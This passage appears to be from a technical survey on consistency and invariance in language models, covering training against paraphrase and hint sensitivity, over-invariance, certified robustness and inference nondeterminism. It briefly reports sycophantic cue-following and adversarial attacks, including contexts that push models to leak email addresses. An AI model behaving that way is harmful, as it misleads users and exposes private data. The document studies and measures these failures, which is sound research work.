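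The variance measure also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it includes only questions that the model gets right under at least one phrasing. If training turns a question with mixed results into one that is always wrong, the question is dropped and the average variance can fall. In a sample of six unstable questions, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing for four, and one of those four answers was wrong.

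The two works differ on how to schedule plain augmentation. The thesis recommends shuffling all examples and phrasings together, while Sadrieh and Štefánik found the most reliable worst-case gains from using one phrasing per batch. Both found that putting every phrasing of an example in the same batch worked poorly, which fits the explanation based on conflicting gradients.

### Learning from the model's own majority

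These methods need right answers for training. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replaced them with the model's own majority vote. Their procedure for each example is:

1. Ask the question in V phrasings and record the model's choice for each.
2. If more than half of the phrasings give the same answer c*, treat c* as correct. Otherwise, skip the example.
3. Train the model to give c* under every phrasing.
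4. Pull the output distributions of the uncertain and dissenting phrasings towards the average of the most confident phrasings that voted for c*.

When the vote is split, the loss is

L = −(λ/V) Σᵥ ln p(c* | xᵥ) + β JS(T) + (w/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} KL(q_s ‖ q̄_T),

where T is the confident group, S contains the other phrasings, and JS(T) is the divergence within T. (The program averages ln p over the tokens of c*.)

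On 11 datasets, the method raised Qwen2.5 3B's agreement between phrasings by 11.6 points and its F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points. Nearly all of this came from step 3, since agreement still rose by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4 without step 4. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement also rose in 64 of 80 combinations.

The method works only where the majority answer is usually right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama 3.2 3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Voting at test time has the same weakness, but training also stores the majority's errors in the model's weights. These experiments also choose answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed labels. In Sadrieh's experiments, this kind of scoring narrowed the gap between the best and worst phrasings, since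 a model can keep ranking the right option first even when its written answers change. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore not carry over to written answers.

### Training models to ignore a hint

Consistency training applies the same idea to additions that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I believe the answer is B". Let x be the question and c the hint, or cue. The aim is

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x).

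Researchers have proposed four versions, which enforce this at different points in the model:

- BCT, by Chua and colleagues, acts on the output. It records the model's answer to the plain question, then trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present.
- ACT, by Irpan and colleagues (2025), acts on activations. It minimises the squared distance between the internal states for the cued prompt and the original model's states for the plain prompt, over the tokens they share after the cue.
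- AttCT, by Gautam and colleagues, matches the attention patterns of the two prompts.
- RMCT, by Imran and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the cued answer equally often with and without the cue.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared all four on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained the models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue placed before it. The cue named the right answer for 239 of the questions.

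All four methods reduced the harm from wrong cues. Before training, a wrong cue of the trained type switched Gemma's answer to the cued option on 49% of the test questions it answered correctly without a cue. After training, this fell to between 9% and 26%. For Llama, it fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. The methods helped less against five other types of cue, and BCT had no overall effect on those in Llama.

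Training Gemma on its own answers to questions without cues reduced cue-following by two thirds as much as BCT did, so not all of BCT's effect on Gemma came from the cues in its training prompts. The same control made Llama follow cues more.

### Right hints lose their influence too

The earlier evaluations used only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues also took questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue, and added a cue naming either the right answer or a different wrong one. The middle columns of the table show how often the model gave the cued answer, before and after training, when the cue preceded the answer options. The last two columns show what share of harmful cue-following each method removed when the cue came at the very start or very end of the prompt.

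| Model and method | Follows a right cue | Follows a wrong cue | Harm removed, cue at start | Harm removed, cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 93% | 7% |
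| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97% | 62% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones under every method. The objective makes this likely because it doesn't depend on whether the cue is correct. If p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) holds exactly, a model that answers a question wrongly on its own must answer it just as wrongly after a correct cue. BCT trains directly against some correct cues, because its target is the model's own answer. Gemma's target disagreed with 144 of the 239 correct cues.

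Before training, the models followed right cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell good hints from bad ones that training could destroy. The training cues were also right only 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, so it was sensible to ignore them. Ignoring cues becomes a problem when a model trained this way is used by people who are often right.

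Gupta and colleagues tried to build that possibility into BCT's targets. Suppose the model alone gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and people who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, with their errors spread evenly. After someone suggests B, Bayes' rule raises its probability to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.067) = 0.84.

Neither sampling targets from such adjusted distributions nor using the answer key to correct or remove wrong targets made the training selective. On Gemma, both changes preserved more of the influence of wrong cues as well as right ones. On Llama, neither change clearly reduced harmful cue following.

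These methods can also fail when the cue changes position. When the cue moved to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harm, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. On Llama, RMCT performed best. Its result on Gemma is less impressive because training left that model answering D to 54% of plain questions, and a model that favours D will seem to resist cues for other letters.

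Among cues of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the harm from cues placed before the options and 17% from cues placed after them, so the greater initial strength of late cues doesn't explain the difference. The causal mask may be part of the reason. A cue at the start can affect the internal state of every later token, and ACT trains the network to remove that effect. Because a cue at the end can't affect the question's tokens, it has to reach the answer by a route that training hardly changed.

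Gupta and colleagues also tested a known circuit, a few attention heads that carry the cue's influence to the answer. When a trained model still followed a wrong cue, they replaced these heads' activations with those from the plain prompt. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, compared with 65% and 82% in the two original models. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So in most of the remaining errors, the cue still influences the answer through this circuit.

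To locate the change, they copied blocks of attention weights from the trained models into the originals. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit. If so, the circuit could still respond to cues that arrive another way.

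Training on cues in all four positions made BCT work for cues at the end of the prompt too, though on Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start. Cues that pointed to the correct answer still lost their influence. More varied augmentation can therefore widen the invariance, but it doesn't teach the model when invariance is appropriate.

### Self-consistency as a general training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should train for relations between answers much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. A flattering answer to one user and a contradictory one to another may each look fine, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. Their objective adds a consistency term to an ordinary training objective J:

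maximise J(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

The function φ is 0 if the answers are related as they should be and −1 otherwise. It can express invariance, equivariance and logical relations, such as not affirming two statements that contradict each other. It can also require a model's description of its own behaviour to match what it does.

The best argument for this programme is that checking how two answers relate is often easier than knowing the right one. A person can see that two answers conflict without knowing which is correct, so developers could train on questions that have no answer key. Hejabi and colleagues' results give this some support, since their method used no labels and improved both agreement and accuracy on most datasets.

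Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might satisfy φ with evasive or useless answers, so they recommend keeping an ordinary objective alongside it. They do not say when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. According to Gupta and colleagues, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

Choosing the relation is a harder problem, as the experiments on cues show. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance, and would require a model to give equivalent answers to questions that differ only in the user's stated preference. But a user's stated belief about the answer can be evidence, and a model that satisfied the requirement perfectly would ignore it even when the user was right. One could restrict φ to cases where the user's remark carries no information, but someone would then have to identify those cases,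 which may be as hard as answering the question.

Pres and colleagues also hope that training on some relations will teach models to respect others, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow new instructions. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The effects of majority-vote training carried over to most new datasets, but PPCL's agreement did not hold when the task changed, and most of the protection against cues depended on the cue's position.

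Rewarding correct answers directly is a more promising approach to selectivity. Gupta and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models kept their performance when the cue was right. This reward scores each answer separately and needs an answer key.

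## When the right answer should change with the wording

A model is over-invariant when it keeps its answer after a change in wording that should have altered it. For example, many language models still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" An over-invariant model can also be sensitive to harmless rewording. Tests that only use paraphrases can't detect over-invariance, because a model that gives every prompt the same answer passes them all.

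### The minority-error bound

Suppose a group of rewrites turns a question into four versions, and users type each version equally often. The right answer is "yes" for three versions and "no" for the fourth. An invariant model has to give all four the same answer. Its best choice is "yes", which is wrong a quarter of the time, so its error rate is at least one quarter, however large the model is and however much data it learns from.

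Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general version. Let p(z) be the probability that the input z occurs, and y*(z) its right answer. On an orbit O, an invariant model gives a single answer y, so its share of errors there is at least

k(O) = min_y Σ p(z), summed over the z in O with y*(z) ≠ y.

The model's error rate is at least the sum of k(O) over all orbits. A model that gives the most probable right answer for each orbit reaches this limit. Each version counts in proportion to its probability. If users type the "no" version 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the best invariant answer is "no", and the minimum error is 30%.

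Predicting a probability doesn't avoid the problem. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the best single prediction for the four equally likely versions is 0.75. Its mean squared error is the variance of the right answers, (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 ≈ 0.19.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Few symmetries are right or wrong for a whole task, so Wang and colleagues classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g. For an equivariant model and an input x that can occur, the equivariance is:

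- correct if gx can also occur and y*(gx) = g y*(x);
- incorrect if gx can occur but y*(gx) ≠ g y*(x);
- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

Half turns of printed digits give correct, incorrect and extrinsic cases. A 0 remains a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that isn't a digit. Reordering answer options is correct for the planet question, incorrect for many questions with an option such as "both A and B", and extrinsic for numerical questions if exam writers always list the numbers from smallest to largest.

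In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network to be invariant to quarter turns and reflections of printed digits. Sixes and nines made up a fifth of the images, and the network should misread half of them, which would limit its accuracy to 90%. It scored 92.5%, while an unconstrained network scored 96.6%. It probably beat the limit because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the two aren't in the same orbit.

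Extrinsic equivariance never forces an error in this way, because the conflicting input doesn't occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three terms, suggested that it may even help a network learn. But extrinsic equivariance can hide a useful clue. Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirror image never matched a real scene. A mirror-symmetric network couldn't use left and right directly and had to learn the shades instead. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Ignoring the order of sorted numerical options would remove a similar clue, since the second option is always the second smallest.

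### How much symmetry to impose

When a symmetry holds only approximately, a designer can impose part of it. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, derive a bound on the resulting error. Let λ be the share of the group's transformations that the model must respect exactly, and n the number of training examples. For a finite group and enough data, the part of the bound that depends on λ is

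C²λ^{2/d} + C₁/√(nλ).

Here d is the dimension of the group, and C is larger when the right answer changes quickly under the transformations. The first term is the error from imposing a symmetry that the task lacks, and it grows with λ. The second is the error from having limited data, and it shrinks as λ grows because the model learns about more inputs from each example.

For d = 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the best value,

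λ* = (C₁ / (4C²√n))^{2/5}.

With C = C₁ = 0.04, λ* falls from 0.13 for a million examples to 0.05 for a hundred million, so the designer should impose less symmetry when there is more data.

This calculation minimises an upper bound, so the best λ for a real model may differ. The theory is attractive for text because the transformations needn't form a group. However, C is large if a tiny change can reverse the right answer, as inserting "not" does. Petrache and Trivedi note that their results don't cover Sₙ, the group of all reorderings, which is the group that matters for answer options.

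### From images to antonyms

Several early studies of over-invariance used image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that almost any image could be changed to depict something else without changing a network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reported that training networks to ignore small perturbations made them more vulnerable to such changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images so that people saw a different class, but kept the changes small enough that some networks provably gave the same answers as before, which were now wrong.

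Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. Their models predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack succeeds if swapping in synonyms changes the model's answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if swapping in one antonym leaves the answer unchanged. The table gives results for BERT, a language model from 2018.

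| Training | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With random synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on synonyms alone made the model less likely to change its answer after either a synonym or an antonym swap, including when the antonym should have changed it. The method in the last row pulls the internal states for synonym versions together and pushes those for antonym versions apart. It did better than ordinary training in both columns, but protected less well against synonym attacks than synonym training did. Some successful antonym attacks aren't errors, because an antonym doesn't always change the relationship between two sentences.

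A contrast set tests for both faults. It contains an example and several close variants, each with its own right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes counting a model as consistent only if it gets every example in the set right. A model that always gives the same answer fails whenever the right answers differ.

### Small edits that reverse the answer

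Recent models still often fail to change their answer when a question is negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions from six benchmarks. After answering the original question correctly, the eight models they tested gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

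Negation does affect the models' internal processing. In Gemma 3 12B, it shifted the internal state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction for every question, and subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Yoon and colleagues found that the shift weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the model is very confident of "Madrid", the weakening may not be enough to change the answer, which would explain why models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident.

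Some of these repetitions may be sensible, since "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a reader might take "not" for a typing error. The wording of another test also makes it hard to tell whether the models were wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored at least 60 points lower on questions beginning "does it not follow" than on other negated questions. In ordinary English, people often answer "yes" to "Does it not follow?" to mean that it does follow.

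In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version, which suggests that they were recalling the old answer. Extended reasoning might have helped the models, but Fascendini and colleagues ran them without it.

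In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped words such as "max" and "min" in 50 programming problems. Only 54% of the resulting programs stopped passing the tests for the original problem, and some of those may have failed because of ordinary bugs. When the researchers also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the figure rose to 66%. With the original names, a model could be asked to find a minimum with a function called "find_max", so it was partly choosing between conflicting instructions.

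An over-invariant model can also appear to hold a moral position. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed actions such as robbing a store 29% of the time when the statement was worded "They should", but disagreed with the "should not" version 80% of the time. The models apparently tended to reject both a statement and its negation, so neither answer is good evidence of what they would recommend.

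### Questions from a French speaker and a child

Often the answer should change in the same way as the question. An English question translated into French, for example, should usually get the same answer in French. If f is the model and g translates text into French, this is the equivariance condition f(gx) = g f(x). An invariant model would answer the French question in English, just as it answered the original.

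The language of a prompt can be evidence of where the user is. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example "What is the emergency number?", which should get a local answer. They tested four methods of making a model treat languages alike, using Gemma 12B and six languages. All four improved average accuracy on general exam questions and lowered it on questions about local customs with the country's name removed. One method gained 1.9 points on the exam questions and lost 3.4 on the local ones. Language is only a rough guide to location, though, since a French speaker needs 112 in Paris and 911 in Montreal.

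When the wording of a question suggests that a child is asking, the form of the reply should become simpler while its factual content stays invariant. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) asked 13 models 500 questions, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, with and without details suggesting that the speaker was a child. With the details, the replies scored an average of 0.89 points higher on a five-point scale of suitability for children, so the form changed as it should. But the share of replies that an AI judge marked as factually inaccurate rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, which a test of suitability alone would have missed. Some of this rise may not reflect real errors, because the added details changed the questions slightly and the judge may have penalised harmless simplifications.

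### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means to ignore one feature of a text. Let Z be the feature, such as the genre of the film in a review, and let X(z) be the review as it would have read if the genre had been z and all else had stayed the same. For a predictor f, counterfactual invariance to Z means that changing the genre alone never changes the prediction:

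f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Veitch and colleagues look for signs of invariance in ordinary data because nobody can observe the same review written about two genres. The right sign depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. If the reviewer's rating Y shapes the text, as in film reviews, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating. If the text instead causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the output must be independent of Z overall, provided that common causes are the only other link between Z and the votes and that the data were not selected based on both.

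Choosing the wrong test can make a predictor less accurate. Suppose comedies and horror films are equally common in the data, and 80% of comedies but only 40% of horror films get good ratings. A perfect predictor passes the test within each rating but fails the overall test, because it predicts more good ratings for comedies. A predictor that passes the overall test must predict good ratings equally often for both genres, so it is wrong on at least 20% of reviews. Many causal structures can produce the same pattern of ratings, genres and words, so the data alone can't identify the right structure.

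Even a predictor that passes the right independence test may not be counterfactually invariant. Suppose half the reviews in each genre use the word "I", and a predictor labels a comedy review good if it contains "I" and a horror review good if it doesn't. It labels half the reviews in each genre good, so its output is independent of genre, yet changing only the genre would flip every prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that passing such a test puts no limit on how often predictions would change. They also show that if Z affects every feature of the input, then in almost all models with discrete variables, only a constant predictor is counterfactually invariant. A user's dialect may come close to affecting every feature, since it can affect any word in a prompt.

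### Who decides which rewrites shouldn't matter?

Even complete causal knowledge wouldn't settle which features a model should ignore. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement" for the analyst, and there is a good argument that it is partly a judgement about values. If a change of wording shouldn't matter, then both wordings deserve the same reply. For many requests, people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether they do, because they disagree about whose interests the reply should serve.

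*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) examines models that infer a user's background from the wording of a prompt and adjust their replies to it. If a user asks "What color is a football?", the spelling suggests an American, for whom the answer is brown. If the user writes "colour", the ball is probably black and white. Most people would welcome this adjustment, but few would accept worse help with schoolwork for a pupil whose writing suggests a poor family. A reply tailored to someone who believes misinformation may please that person but harm others. In all three cases, the wording reveals the user's background and the background changes the reply, so this causal structure can't explain why we judge the cases differently. The paper suggests asking whether the adjustment does more good than harm, whether it is legal, and whether users know about it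 and agree to it.

Many tasks fix their symmetries by definition, regardless of anyone's values. Moving Mercury from option B to option C doesn't change which planet is closest to the Sun, and renaming a bound variable doesn't change a theorem. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) discusses a choice between cancer treatments in which one description gives the number of patients who survive and another gives the number who die. Its formal framework treats the two descriptions as different unless the modeller adds an assumption that links them. Arithmetic justifies that assumption, since if 90 out of 100 patients survive, 10 die.

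This reply works wherever a task comes with a definition of a right answer, though choosing the task still involves value judgments. The developer of a general assistant can't avoid them, because they have to decide how it should respond to users' accents, ages and opinions. A blanket rule of consistency is also a decision, as the training that taught models to ignore correct hints showed. Sometimes the developer can leave the choice to the user. For example, an assistant can say that American footballs are brown and soccer balls are usually black and white, or ask a French speaker which country they are calling from.

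## What can be guaranteed about a deployed model

After deciding which rewrites shouldn't change an answer, a developer can look for five kinds of evidence that they don't. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, where f is the system, x is a prompt and x′ is a rewrite of x.

| Guarantee | Statement | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | f(gx) = f(x) for every g and x | every prompt | a known group of rewrites, exact arithmetic |
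| Mean-square | the root-mean-square error is at most ε | a typical form of a prompt | a group, randomly drawn rewrites |
| Certified | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ on a list | one prompt and its listed variants | every variant on the list keeps the meaning |
| Statistical | with 95% confidence, f(x′) ≠ f(x) at most a share ε of the time | random prompts from one source | independent draws, an unchanged system |
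| Tested only | no failures so far | the rewrites someone tried | none |

Exact guarantees come from an architecture such as Set-LLM or from canonicalization, such as sorting the answer options. They hold for untested prompts, but only for rewrites that a program can handle by rule. Averaging over sampled rewrites allows large errors on a few forms of a prompt. A certificate allows no errors on the rewrites it lists, but a new one has to be computed for each prompt, so neither guarantee is stronger in every respect. Most evidence on paraphrases comes from tests alone.

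### Certified word substitutions

Researchers first certified small text classifiers. Each word in a film review gets a list of allowed substitutes, such as "movies" for "films", and the certificate has to show that no combination of substitutes changes the verdict. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a median of 10³¹ combinations per review, far too many to run. They used interval bound propagation instead:

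1. For each word, find the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its substitutes.
2. At each layer of the network, compute the lowest and highest value that each number could take, given the ranges from the layer before.
3. If the right label wins even with the worst values in the final ranges, no combination can change it.

The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose a word has two possible vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer adds the coordinates. Both vectors give 1, but the box that bounds them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed range runs from 0 to 2. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that any substitution changes the label. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. On film reviews, with an adversary choosing the substitutes, these networks reached 75% accuracy, compared with 8% for ordinary training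 and 35% for data augmentation.

Their networks were shallow, which matters because the ranges can widen at every layer. If each layer doubles the width, 12 layers multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this is why the method gave no usable result for BERT.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the problem by treating the network as a black box. Their method, randomized smoothing, replaces every word with a random member of a set of similar words, runs the classifier on many such versions, and returns the most common label. Let qₓ be the smallest share of its set that the word x has in common with the set of any allowed synonym. After an attacker swaps some words, one can pair up the random versions of the old and new texts so that they are identical with probability at least the product of the qₓ. The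 probability of any label can therefore change by at most

q = 1 − Π qₓ,

and the verdict can't change if the top label leads the next one by more than 2q. If three words have qₓ = 0.95 and the rest have qₓ = 1, then q = 0.14 and a lead of 0.29 is enough. With 20 such words, q = 0.64, and the lead would have to exceed 1.28, which is impossible.

Ye and colleagues followed chains of synonyms to make the overlap large. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, all its words share one set, so qₓ = 1 and the average is exactly invariant, just as it is over the orbit of a group. But meaning drifts along a chain, and when they raised the limit from 100 words to 1,000, a small network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% to 68%. They certified the right answer for 87% of reviews using BERT and a limit of 100. An attack on ordinary BERT had cut its accuracy from 91% to 20%.

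Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, extended smoothing to large language models, for tasks such as classifying text and solving mathematical word problems. Their program hides random words, fills the gaps with synonyms, keeps the largest cluster of similar versions, and takes a vote. If s of the n words stay visible and an attacker changes d words, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

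Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The certificate requires a lead of more than 2γΔ, where γ, a number from 0 to 1, stands for how stable the replacements are. With 4 of 20 words visible, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word and 0.51 for three, so certifying three changes requires a γ below 1.

This certificate needs more assumptions than the one in *SAFER*. Hiding a changed word makes the two texts identical only if the replacement doesn't depend on the hidden word. If "thoughtful" and "polite" have different synonyms, the texts can still differ, so the result depends on choosing γ correctly. The program also counts votes only within the largest cluster, although the bound concerns all the random versions. And because a language model shortens the text first, the certificate covers changes to the shortened text, but rewording the original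 could change which words are kept.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, usually tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Methods that analyse the network's internals avoid this sampling, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies behaviour over sets of paraphrases, still works at the scale of GPT-2 and a tiny version of BERT.

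### No failures in 300 tries

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on a network's internals don't work for current models, because the models are too large and their weights are often secret. Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A Lumos program picks a random part of a graph, turns it into a prompt using a template, runs the model and checks the reply. For the planet question, the graph could contain several openings, several ways to say "closest to", and the six orders of the options.

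Chaudhary and colleagues call statistical certification of this kind the strongest attainable guarantee for real deployments. This seems fair for free rewording, but it is too strong for option order, because sorting the options gives an exact guarantee with any model.

The standard calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose a developer draws 300 independent rewrites of a prompt and finds no violations, meaning that the answer always matches the answer to the original. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

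p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099,

so the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A single violation would have raised the limit to 1.57%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided version, which sets aside half of the 5% for a lower limit. With no violations in 300 tries it gives 1.22%, and getting below 1% takes 368 tries.

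The limit applies only to the distribution that the developer sampled. If speakers of one dialect write 0.5% of the prompts, the model could fail on every one of them and still meet the limit. The draws must also be independent, so ten rewrites of each of 30 questions don't count as 300 draws from the whole range of questions. The limit can also mislead if the developer reports only the models that pass. A model that violates invariance exactly 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing, but a developer who tests 20 such models has a 63% chance that at least one passes.

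Sampling can easily miss rare replies. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible replies to one fixed prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, provided the program that labels replies as harmful is correct. For example, if the search finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0004, the model gives a harmful reply to that prompt at least 0.14% of the time. If that is the true rate, 300 random samples would contain no harmful reply 66% of the time.

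A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also adds up the probabilities of acceptable replies, which gives an upper bound on harm. One could use the same method to compare two wordings of a prompt. If the probability of the reply "Mercury" lies between 0.80 and 0.85 for one wording and between 0.82 and 0.90 for the other, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.10, with no sampling error.

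Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks, with replies of up to 32 tokens, each prompt took about two minutes. By combining their bounds with Clopper–Pearson intervals, they also found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in one distribution made each model more than 10% likely to reveal an email address from a leaked collection. But the method needs the model's next-token probabilities, so most users of a company's interface can't apply it. Its results also hold only for sampling at a temperature of 1.

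### The same prompt, sent a thousand times

The exact theorems treat a model as a fixed function, but the system that serves it may not behave like one. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post, the AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

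The cause is the same kind of rounding that affects Set-LLM. A server processes requests in batches, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The server would give the same output if it received the same set of requests, but users don't control what other people send.

The fix is to add the numbers in the same order for every batch size. In the attention layers, for example, the software splits a long sum into chunks, and Thinking Machines kept the size of the chunks constant instead of their number. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The change made serving slower. A test with a smaller model went from 26 seconds to 55, then down to 42 after the company improved its attention code.

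*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors, like batch size, can change a model's output. This especially affects reasoning models, in which an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by checking several drafted tokens at once. In one test where the model always chose the most likely token, rounding changed the output on 48 of 60 prompts. Selectively rebuilding the model's stored state removed all 48 changes, but took 10.7 runs of the large model per token, while ordinary decoding takes one.

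Sorting the options on such a server still guarantees that the reply has the same distribution for every order the user might type, as long as the server's load doesn't depend on the order. This is because the server receives the same text each time. Two individual replies can still differ. Set-LLM offers less protection, because reordering the options can itself change the rounding.

### When invariance survives composition

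A deployed system usually passes a prompt through several components. Suppose a component a feeds a component b, and a rewrite g of the prompt changes a's output by a known transformation ρ(g), so that a(gx) = ρ(g)a(x). If b responds to that change in a matching way, with b(ρ(g)z) = σ(g)b(z), then

b(a(gx)) = b(ρ(g)a(x)) = σ(g)b(a(x)),

and the whole system is equivariant. It is invariant if σ(g) does nothing.

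Suppose a system passes a prompt through component a, then passes a's output to component b. If a is invariant, b receives the same input for every rewrite, so the system is invariant whatever b does. Canonicalization should therefore come first. If only b is invariant, the system is invariant when a's output changes only in ways that b ignores. For example, if a is a search engine and b is a language model, reordering the options in a prompt might make the search engine return the same passages in a different order, which is harmless if the model ignores their order. But if "fortnight" and "fourteen days" bring up different passages, the model gets two different inputs, and a theorem about its invariance doesn't apply.

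A later component can also break the symmetry if it reads the original prompt as well as the invariant answer. For example, a filter that depends on the user's wording might block the answer to one phrasing and allow the same answer to another. A filter that reads only the reply preserves the symmetry if the replies are identical, but its decision may change if they are paraphrases of each other. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures this fault and tries to remove it through training.

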